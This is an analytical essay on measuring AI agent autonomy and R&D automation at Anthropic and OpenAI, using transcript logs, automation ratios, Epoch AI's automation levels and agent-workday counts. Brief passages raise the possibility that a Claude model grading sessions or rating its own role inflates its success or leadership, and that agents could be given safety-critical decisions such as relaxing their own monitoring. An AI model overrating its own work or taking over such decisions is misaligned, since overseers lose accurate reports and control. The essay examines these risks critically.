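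The disagreement may be partly about what "fourfold" means in the poll. If it mostly reflects quick impressions or work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, doubling the pace of progress may well take a reported fortyfold gain. If it means that every employee does everything four times as fast, Anthropic's estimate is hard to believe. With Redwood Research's own guess of 1.55, the formula gives progress about 18% faster than without AI. In February 2026, a month before the poll, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. He was talking about earlier models and didn't define the speed-up precisely, but his estimate is much closer to Redwood Research's than to what his researchers said about themselves.

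## Logs of Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has published several analyses of Claude Code session transcripts since December 2025. Unlike survey answers, transcripts don't depend on how fast the work felt. The analyses suggest that Claude now does more work between human messages. It is harder to say how much independence that represents, because an agent can go a long time without a message for several reasons.

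### The 200,000 transcripts from 2025

Along with its August 2025 staff survey, Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of its employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls per transcript (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, rated from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
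| Transcripts that involve building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that involve code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

For its tool-call figure, Anthropic averaged the longest unbroken run of calls in each transcript. If Claude makes 2, 3, 4 and 21 calls after four messages, the session counts as 21, although the average run is 7.5. Anthropic makes the figure easy to misread when it writes in its summary that Claude Code "generally handles around 20" actions before it needs human input. In a later study of Claude Code users in general, Anthropic found that one message led to about ten actions on average.

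The complexity scores are automated ratings from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for expert work that would take a person weeks or months. Tasks around 3.2 included fixing Python import errors, and tasks around 3.8 included building a caching system. A rise of 0.6 on this scale can't be converted into hours of work. The rating may also depend partly on how the session went, since an easy problem can look hard after a long struggle.

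Anthropic labeled each transcript with one or more kinds of work, so the share for new features can rise without any other share falling if sessions cover more kinds of work. The new-features label also includes some research. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, mainly used Claude Code for new features in 54.6% of its August sessions, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

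Anthropic sampled transcripts proportionately from the two periods, so its percentages show changes in the mix of work, not in the volume. If staff ran 1,000 sessions a week in February and 5,000 in August (invented numbers), an activity whose share halved from 40% to 20% would still have grown from 400 sessions to 1,000. If the total had stayed at 1,000, that activity would have shrunk to 200. The published percentages would be the same in both cases. Claude Code was also new in February, so some of the change may reflect people learning what to use it for.

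### Longer runs and fewer messages without more independence

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a failing test. In February, Claude runs the test, does two searches, reads three files, makes three edits and runs the test again, which makes ten tool calls. In August, a newer version gets the same request. It runs the test, does five narrower searches, reads six short passages instead of three whole files, and tries four fixes, running the test after each. That makes 1 + 5 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 calls. Both times the engineer typed one message, got a working fix and had the same checking to do. The second run was twice as long only because Claude took smaller steps and needed more attempts. A better agent might have found the bug with its first search and finished in five calls.

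Human turns per transcript can fall even when people send more messages. Suppose an engineer builds a feature in February in one session with six messages. In August, the engineer designs a similar feature in one session and has Claude code it in another, with four messages in each. The average falls from six to four, about the drop Anthropic measured, but messages per feature rise from six to eight because the engineer has to explain the design in the second session.

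Counts of human turns can also be too high. METR warned in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that when a person has Claude Code start further sessions, the messages the model sends to those sessions can look as if a person typed them. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem was probably small there. The problem would matter more at a company where agents routinely start other agents.

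These effects probably don't explain most of the changes in 2025. If staff had mainly been splitting jobs into smaller sessions, the average session should have become simpler, but its rated complexity rose. Longer runs, fewer messages and harder tasks fit Anthropic's view that engineers were handing over more work. But Claude didn't necessarily become twice as independent, because independence needn't grow in proportion to the number of tool calls.

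### Approvals, interruptions and length of turns

A user can supervise Claude Code closely without typing new instructions, for example by approving twenty actions by hand in manual mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers approvals and interruptions among Claude Code users in general.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. If every turn has the same chance of interruption, a four-turn session has a 19% chance of at least one interruption for the newer users and 31% for the experienced ones.

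Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means that neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate is a good measure of independence by itself. Experienced users seem to supervise less than beginners if you count only approvals, but more if you count only interruptions. People also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

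Anthropic also timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. At four turns per session, turns above that percentile occur in at most one session in 250.

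A turn can also get shorter without Claude doing less. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a 40-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 16 minutes. Turns also get shorter when several subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) work at the same time.

Stopping can also be the right thing to do. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the times Claude stopped itself, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent that always chose for itself would have longer turns, but would sometimes take an approach the user didn't want.

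Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is how long a person would need, not how long Claude runs. People also have good reason not to hand over tasks that Claude would fail half the time, at least when checking the result takes a lot of work.

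### Success on open-ended tasks

Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The August average of 5.4 is higher than the 4.1 human turns per transcript in the earlier study for the same month. The two studies must have counted or sampled differently, so their figures don't form one series.

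Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was succeeding in 76% of staff sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one example, training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the problem to a debugging flag.

A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without requiring corrections. A single correction rules out success, even if the researcher then gets an excellent result. If a researcher accepts a subtly wrong result and the judge also misses the mistake, the session might still count as a success. If people read less of Claude's output, they will correct less of it, and the success rate could rise without any improvement in the work.

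The judge may also be too lenient, since it is assessing a closely related model. Simple leniency can't account for the whole increase, however. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a fixed share of failed sessions. The measured success rate can't be lower than that share, and in November 2025 it was about 26%, so the judge was passing at most 26% of failures. If it was equally lenient in May 2026, the true success rate was at least

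(76 − 26) / (100 − 26) ≈ 68%

This calculation fails if newer models make mistakes that are harder for the judge to spot, which is quite possible on problems where nobody knows what the answer should look like. Staff may also have brought different problems to Claude in May, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the success rates in the short term.

The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. For its June 2026 study of Claude Code users in general, Anthropic used a classifier to check sessions for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or explicit confirmation from the user. Among people in software jobs, 34% of sessions that produced code were successes with such evidence, while 89% were at least partial successes by the classifier's judgement alone. Many of the sessions without hard evidence may have gone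 well.

### Time spent waiting for people

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Their evidence includes the finding, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person and the rest working.

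The waiting figure covers interactive sessions, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Wilmers and colleagues excluded waits of more than 30 minutes when they counted agents' working hours. If the waiting figure has no such limit, it includes sessions that people left open. For example, an agent that works for 12 minutes and then waits an hour while its user has lunch would spend 83% of the session waiting.

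Even without lunch breaks, a high waiting share doesn't mean that agents are very independent. If an agent works for a minutes at a time and a person takes h minutes to reply, then

waiting share = h / (h + a)

If an agent works for ten minutes and its user then takes ten minutes to reply, the agent spends 50% of the time waiting. If the agent becomes four times faster and the user's reply time stays the same, the waiting share rises to 80%, although the agent does no more work per message. If the agent instead works alone for 40 minutes per message, the share falls to 20%. The median turn among Claude Code users in early 2026 lasted 45 seconds. An agent working for that long at a time would spend 80% of the time waiting if its user took three minutes to reply.

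People take longer to reply to each agent when they run several sessions in parallel. With five sessions open, each waiting 80% of the time, an average of one agent is working at any moment. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, observed in the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an agent waiting for a reply uses little computing power, so the wait matters only if the person would have had something useful for it to do.

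Still, the people supervising these agents have trouble keeping up. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial things as urgently as with emergencies. In engineering and research, reading everything a person's agents write in a week would take 424 hours, far more than the 168 hours in a week. In response, staff have had Claude help with the supervision. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing their output or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. This could also lower the number of human turns, because a person doesn't have to type a message when one agent answers another's question.

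### Who chooses the method and who chooses the goal

Anthropic's June 2026 study is the only one of these analyses that measures planning and execution decisions separately. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people work outside Anthropic, which had a little over 3,500 employees in October 2026. Even if every employee were in the sample, they would be only about 1.5% of the people in it.

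A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A single measure of autonomy would hide this difference. At these average rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, Claude would make 3 of the planning decisions and 32 of the execution decisions. That is 70% of all decisions, even though the user made most of the planning decisions.

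The 30% of planning decisions that Claude makes may include very few choices of goal, because planning also covers which approach to take and what counts as done. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model is bad at long sums. Claude chooses to compare the model's answers on sums of different lengths, and stops once it finds a pattern. Claude has made two of the three planning decisions, but the researcher chose the goal. The researcher may also have rejected five other questions before opening the session, and the transcript would not include those choices.

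In the study, longer runs of tool calls tended to go with both more independence for Claude and more expertise in the user. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A message from someone the classifier rated a novice led to about five actions, and one from someone it rated an expert led to about 12. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce. Such precise instructions can give Claude a lot to do while leaving the important choices to the user.

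These percentages may not apply to Anthropic's researchers, who know Claude better and often work on less defined problems. Anthropic describes a similar division in its June 2026 account of its own engineering, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It says Claude still has large gaps in judgement about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research.

The June study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents are likely to work with the least supervision in this kind of use. For example, if a researcher decides what a set of experiments is for and leaves an agent to run them overnight, the agent may have to make every decision that comes up before morning.

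## Automation ratios in Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic also publishes figures on its customers, some of which cover requests sent by software with nobody present. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in early 2025, reports how often customers hand a task over to Claude and how often they work through it together. By this measure, 79% of Claude Code conversations in April 2025 were "automation". This ratio doesn't measure autonomy, and it can be high even when Claude decides almost nothing. It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers, who have better models and more practice, give Claude even more autonomy than customers do.

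### Five patterns of use

The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), sampled conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. A Claude model sorted the conversations into five patterns, and the researchers saw only aggregated results.

| Pattern | Counts as | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks for a function that sorts dates, takes it and leaves |
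| Feedback loop | Automation | A user asks for a fix, runs the script and pastes in each new error until it works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user and Claude develop a web page, and the user asks for changes after seeing each version |
| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | A user who has written a database query asks Claude to check its logic |

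The automation ratio is the share of conversations in the first two patterns:

automation ratio = (directive + feedback loop) / all conversations

A few conversations fit none of the patterns, so automation and augmentation usually add up to slightly less than 100%.

Feedback loops are the hardest pattern to classify as automation or augmentation. In the first report, nearly all of them were about coding and debugging, with the user passing errors back to Claude. Anthropic counts these conversations as automation, even though a user may spend an hour on one. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the demand for skills, used the index's data but counted feedback loops as augmentation, and reported 21.3% automation. Adding the 32.5% that were feedback loops, as Anthropic does, would raise that to 53.8%.

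The boundary between feedback loops and task iteration is also unclear. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration with a user who likes a draft marketing strategy but asks for concrete metrics. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated a feedback loop with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. These look like the same kind of exchange, but task iteration counts as augmentation and a feedback loop counts as automation.

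### The ratio by product and date

| Data from | Claude.ai | Programming interface (API) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 41% | | |
| April 2025 | 49% (coding only) | | 79% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% | |
| November 2025 | 45% | About 75% | |
| February 2026 | 44% | Sharply lower | |

Most of the Claude.ai figures come from Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), which gives 41% for the first period. Handa and colleagues reported 43% for that period. The latest figure comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 report. The trade site PPC Land gives the matching augmentation figure, 53%. In its own text, Anthropic says only that augmentation rose slightly.

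The newest report, Anthropic's *Cadences* (June 2026), uses each person's automation share to interpret a survey, but its main text gives no overall ratio. It says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, since more of the work now happens in long agent sessions.

The Claude Code figure comes from Anthropic's *AI's impact on software development* (2025), which compared 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025. On Claude Code, 43.8% were directive and 35.8% were feedback loops, compared with 27.5% and 21.3% on Claude.ai. Both categories count as automation, so a person was still sending feedback in almost half of the "automated" conversations on Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that feedback loops require supervision and that agents blur the boundary between automation and augmentation.

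Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified 77% of API records from August 2025 as automation and 12% as augmentation; the other 11% fit neither. They explain that a business's program typically supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the output goes straight to a customer or another program. The API figures may include Claude Code use, because Claude Code can send its requests through the API. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of the API sample.

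### Why the ratio can change when ability doesn't

The September 2025 report, based on August data, was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation on Claude.ai and the first to use Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. When Appel and colleagues reran the same conversations with the previous classifier, Sonnet 3.7, automation was 45% instead of 49%. About 4% of conversations fitted neither group, so augmentation would probably still have been ahead, at around 51%. They also found that directive use rose significantly with both classifiers and across many occupations, so some of the change since January was real.

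By November 2025 the ratio had dropped back to 45%, and Anthropic had changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of such changes as modest, but the ratio fell by four points, the same as the gap between the two classifiers on the August data. Over the whole period from January 2025 to February 2026, it rose by only three points. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, and there may be one, but the overall ratio is weak evidence for it.

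Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged more back-and-forth in the autumn of 2025. Any move by coders from Claude.ai to Claude Code explains almost none of the fall in Claude.ai's ratio. Software conversations on Claude.ai were about seven points more automated than others, but coding and mathematical tasks fell only from 36% to 34% of conversations there between August and November. Losing those two points would lower the ratio by about 0.14 points (0.02 × 7).

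An influx of new users can also raise the automation ratio. According to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to give it directive requests. Suppose newcomers automate 50% of their conversations and experienced users 40%. If newcomers go from 20% to 60% of all conversations, the ratio rises from 42% to 46% without anyone changing how they work. The February 2026 sample included many first-time users because Anthropic was running Super Bowl advertisements that week. Coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The overall ratio barely changed, but influences like these may have cancelled out.

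Better models can lower the automation ratio. In a study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Debugging produces many feedback loops, which count as automation. If having fewer bugs to fix lets people spend more time planning new features with Claude, those conversations may count as task iteration instead, which would lower the ratio.

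Large changes in what people do may not affect the automation ratio at all. In early 2025, a user without an agent might have run a script ten times and pasted ten errors into the chat. An agent does all of this after a single message. The conversation changes from a feedback loop to directive, and the person has far less to do, but both patterns count as automation. The Claude.ai data shows signs of this shift. Between January and August 2025, directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% while the automation ratio rose only from 41% to 49%, so feedback loops must have fallen from about 14% to 10%.

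### Requests from software

A program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices and asks for the total on each one creates 10,000 directive requests, even if Claude only copies a number from each page. The automation ratio is high because the business set up the program to run without a person who could ask follow-up questions.

Each API record also contains only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links a request to earlier ones. A Claude.ai conversation with 13 rounds of messages is one record, but the same exchange through the API could be 13 records, and several of those might look like complete tasks handed over in a single prompt.

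Splitting work up can also lower measured automation. Claude Code divides coding jobs into smaller API calls, and as its share of the API sample grew, automation in that sample "decreased sharply". PPC Land attributes the decrease to a change in how workflows are classified. For example, a call in which one agent has Claude check another agent's code might count as validation, and so as augmentation, even though no person is involved. That example is a guess, but it seems unlikely that businesses were giving Claude less independence just as they adopted a coding agent in large numbers.

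### Automation and autonomy

Since January 2026, Anthropic has rated autonomy separately from automation, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because it is directive, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make.

In the November 2025 data, the API had a higher automation ratio than Claude.ai, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. About three quarters of API records were automation, compared with 45% of Claude.ai conversations. Claude.ai tasks were also longer. They would have taken a person an estimated 3.1 hours without AI, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. Part of this gap may come from looking at API requests one at a time.

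In the June 2026 report, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on autonomy than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for work beyond coding. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

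Better models don't explain all of this difference, since Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher among conversations that used Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The people who choose Claude Code may also be more inclined to delegate, whichever product they use. Either way, the autonomy recorded in a company's logs could rise because its staff switched tools, even if the models had not improved.

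### From customers to AI laboratories

The users in the index are a poor stand-in for AI researchers. The Claude.ai samples exclude Team and Enterprise accounts, and only 46% of conversations in November 2025 were for work. In the April 2025 coding data, students, academics, hobbyists and people following tutorials accounted for about half of the use. Much of the code was for websites and apps. About 5% of API traffic in August 2025 was for developing and evaluating AI systems, but that could include a retailer testing its customer-service chatbot.

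The models used also differ. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic's larger Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic's research teams were already using Mythos Preview in March.

Even if Anthropic published the automation ratio for its own researchers, it could easily mislead. Suppose a researcher gives Claude nine small chores in a day, such as renaming a variable or converting a file, and Claude does each one straight away. In a tenth conversation, which lasts six hours, Claude proposes and runs experiments while the researcher comments on each result. The automation ratio is 90%, all of it from the chores. If the researcher uses an ordinary script for the chores the next day, the ratio falls to zero, though Claude is doing as much research as before. If Claude instead runs the experiments overnight from a single prompt, they count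 as one directive conversation, the same as renaming a variable.

In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, four months after the 79% figure for Claude Code customers, most respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The two figures don't conflict, because the survey covered all of a person's work and the index counts conversations. But a prediction based on the customer ratio would have greatly overestimated how much work staff said they could fully delegate.

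Experience with Claude might also lower the automation ratio. Anthropic had earlier suggested that sophisticated users would automate more, but the March 2026 report found that the longest-standing users delegate less. AI research was among the kinds of request that came from these users. If Anthropic's own researchers behave the same way, they could have a lower automation ratio than the average customer while giving Claude much harder work.

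The data better support a weaker inference, that staff who work through agents probably leave more of the execution to Claude than the average chat user does. Autonomy ratings were higher on Claude Code. Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 customers to samples of their sessions, and people with a higher automation share reported that AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, or they may delegate because they already believed it. These findings are weak evidence about research autonomy, because even Claude Code customers made about 70% of the planning decisions themselves.

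### A method outsiders can check

The index is still more useful than most internal figures in one respect, because outsiders can see how Anthropic produced it. Anthropic has published its definitions of the five patterns, its sample dates and its changes of classifier. The reports up to March 2026 all used week-long samples and the same five patterns, so readers can at least look for a trend. The June 2026 report switched to continuous sampling and grouped chat with Cowork, so later ratios may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

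The public dataset that accompanies *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* and the later reports lists the number of conversations in each pattern by country. For one week in February 2026, it lists 4,704 Claude.ai conversations from the United Arab Emirates, of which 1,533 were directive and 438 were feedback loops. Counting both as automation gives a ratio of 1,971 / 4,704, or 42%. Readers who would count feedback loops as augmentation can recalculate the ratio as 33%. People outside Google cannot recalculate its 75% figure for new code in this way.

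Outsiders can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the classifier's choice of pattern for each one. Handa and colleagues had people check a sample of the classifications, but warned that some noise was likely and that they couldn't see what users did with Claude's answers after leaving the chat. A directive conversation therefore counts as automation even if the user later rewrites the answer extensively.

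## Ratings of AI-led research and counts of agent labour

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own AI research rather than on code in general. Anthropic rated how much of that research Claude leads. OpenAI reported how long its agents run, what they cost and how often they succeed. Both companies used a list of research tasks that Epoch AI had published in June.

### The task list and the six levels

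Economists who study automation often start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. That could describe almost anything people do at an AI company. Epoch AI wrote its own task list to see which parts of the job a better benchmark score affects.

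Each of the six phases is divided into subcategories of tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer distinctions among tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

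Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, from automation level 0 (AL0) to automation level 5 (AL5). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Who does the work | Example: a training run has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
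| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests a cause, and the engineer tests it and writes the fix |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent searches the logs, the engineer picks the likeliest cause, and the agent writes a fix |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to get the run going again and approves its fix |
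| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, fixes it and restarts the run |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for instance, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

The list also includes decisions about which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. But it leaves out safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). A company could therefore hand a safety-critical decision to an agent without changing its rating on any task in the list.

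### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The R&D Automation Index covers the first. Anthropic rates how automated its work is on tasks like those on Epoch AI's list, with Claude doing most of the rating, and reports the share of its AI R&D at each automation level.

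In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large chunks of the work and a person makes the decisions. Anthropic found no part of the work it measured in which Claude was fully autonomous. Together, these figures imply that 64% to 74% of the work was at AL3.

AL4 is a looser standard than "full delegation" in Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, at least as some respondents understood that term. If a researcher asks Claude for an analysis and accepts it after requesting two revisions, Claude may well have led the task, even though the researcher stayed involved.

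The rise to 26% does not establish Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment decisions, to agents. Watching a training run overnight or fixing a data pipeline can also be an AL4 task. Elsewhere, their paper says that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Anthropic published only totals for all its AI R&D, so the 26% could be almost entirely building and running things, or it could include a good deal of choosing and judging.

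A share of "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a project has four tasks and Claude leads two of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Claude's level | Tasks count equally | Weighted by researchers' hours | Weighted by agents' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to try | AL2 | 25% | 30% | 2% |
| Write the code | AL4 | 25% | 15% | 70% |
| Watch the run | AL4 | 25% | 5% | 20% |
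| Interpret the result | AL3 | 25% | 50% | 8% |
| Total led by Claude | | 50% | 20% | 90% |

For the same project and the same ratings, the share of work that Claude leads ranges from 20% to 90%, depending on how tasks are weighted. Weighting by agents' output gives almost no importance to deciding what to try, because a decision takes few words. Weighting by researchers' hours makes a task count for less once Claude leads it, because people then spend less time on it. In this example, coding and watching runs may have filled most of the researchers' week before Claude could do them.

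### Claude as the rater

A Claude model that overrates its own part in the work would push the index up. But a constant tendency to overrate can't explain the increase since February. Less than 1% of the work was rated AL4 then, so the rater can't have been mistaking much AL3 work for AL4. For errors to account for most of the 26%, the rater must have become more lenient since. This could happen if a newer model did the rating, or if long and tidy agent transcripts look more independent than they are. When Anthropic changed the classifier for its Economic Index, the automation ratio for the same conversations moved by four points, and an error of that size would be small compared with a rise of more than 25 points.

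Session records leave out the choices people make beforehand, which is probably a bigger problem. If a team spends a morning choosing an idea and then asks Claude in one sentence to test it, a rater who sees only the session would probably rate the task AL4, and the morning's discussion might not count as work at all.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also hard to apply to much ordinary work with agents. For example, an engineer with failing tests might ask an agent for a fix, reject two of its edits and merge the rest. The task is AL3 if rejecting the edits counts as making the decisions, but AL4 if it counts as correcting the agent's course.

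When many tasks are near the boundary, a small change in how people work can cause a large change in the index. Suppose we measured independence on a continuous version of the scale, and Anthropic's tasks were spread evenly between 2.95 and 3.95 in February and between 3.25 and 4.25 in August. If every task had moved up by 0.3 of a level, the share at 4 or above would have risen from zero to 25%. A slightly stricter rater, who required 4.1, would report 15% for August, and a slightly more generous one, who required 3.9, would report 35%.

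I therefore expect two careful raters to disagree about whether the August figure should be 15% or 35%, but to agree that it was much higher than February's.

 

### Two research lines with the same average

A company-wide average can also hide where the AI-led tasks are. Suppose two companies each have two lines of research of equal size, one on better training data and the other on faster training code. Each line repeats the same four tasks.

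| Task | Company A, data | Company A, speed | Company B, data | Company B, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next experiment | AL3 | AL3 | AL3 | AL4 |
| Write the code | AL4 | AL4 | AL3 | AL4 |
| Run the experiment | AL4 | AL4 | AL3 | AL4 |
| Judge the result | AL3 | AL3 | AL3 | AL4 |

If all tasks count equally, both companies have an average level of 3.5. In both, Claude leads 50% of the work, all work is at AL3 or above, and none is fully autonomous, so Anthropic's published figures would be the same for both.

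At company A, people closely direct how every experiment is chosen and how every result is judged. If they go on holiday, research stops within a day. At company B, Claude leads every step of the work on speed, judging each result and picking the next experiment while people supervise and approve. Company B has much more research autonomy in that line of work and less in the other.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a line of research like the one on speed as "effectively automated". That slightly overstates it, because at AL4 a person still corrects and approves the work. How much that review matters depends on how carefully the person checks, which the automation level doesn't record. But their main point is right that a company could have such a line long before its overall index approached 100%. If that line made up 26% of the company's work and Claude led nothing else, the index would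 be the same as Anthropic's in August.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI measures agent effort in agent workdays. An agent workday is eight hours of agent running time, the length of a standard human working day. OpenAI divides the total by the number of days its people work:

ratio = (hours that agents run / 8) / human workdays

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, ten researchers working one day each would have agents running for 248 hours in total. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

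A ratio of 5.7 means agents run for about 46 hours for each day a person works. Spread over 24 hours, that is an average of 1.9 agents at a time per person. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its figures cover most, but not all, of its agent use.

The September report, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", also describes how much researchers used coding agents. In January the typical researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. Over a year of 250 working days, these amounts come to $150,000, $1.75 million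 and $5.75 million. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but some researchers' agents probably still cost more than the researchers.

A count of the hours agents run can miss most of the change in spending on them. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' agent use at customer prices. If that value had doubled every month from mid-August to mid-November, it would have grown eightfold, while the agent workday ratio grew by only 84%. Each hour of agent time would then have cost over four times as much, perhaps because researchers had moved to more expensive models. This is only an illustration, because Emberson's estimate may cover different months.

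### Why effort isn't independence

OpenAI's November report lists agent use and how researchers spend their time under "inputs", and lines of code, experiments and a model capability score under "outputs". Agent workdays belong under inputs because they measure how much agent labour a company buys or supplies to itself. They don't measure how much help the agents needed.

Suppose three researchers each use one agent workday:

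- Ana gives an agent one request in the morning, and it works alone for eight hours.
- Ben runs eight agents for an hour each and sends every one of them a correction every five minutes.
- Chloe gives the same bug to sixteen agents, lets each work for half an hour, and keeps the best fix.

The count of agent labour is the same for all three, although Ana's agent was by far the most independent. Ben directed his agents closely, and most of the agent work Chloe paid for went into fixes she threw away. If a new model does Ana's task in two hours, her count falls by three quarters, even though the agent has done the same work with no more help.

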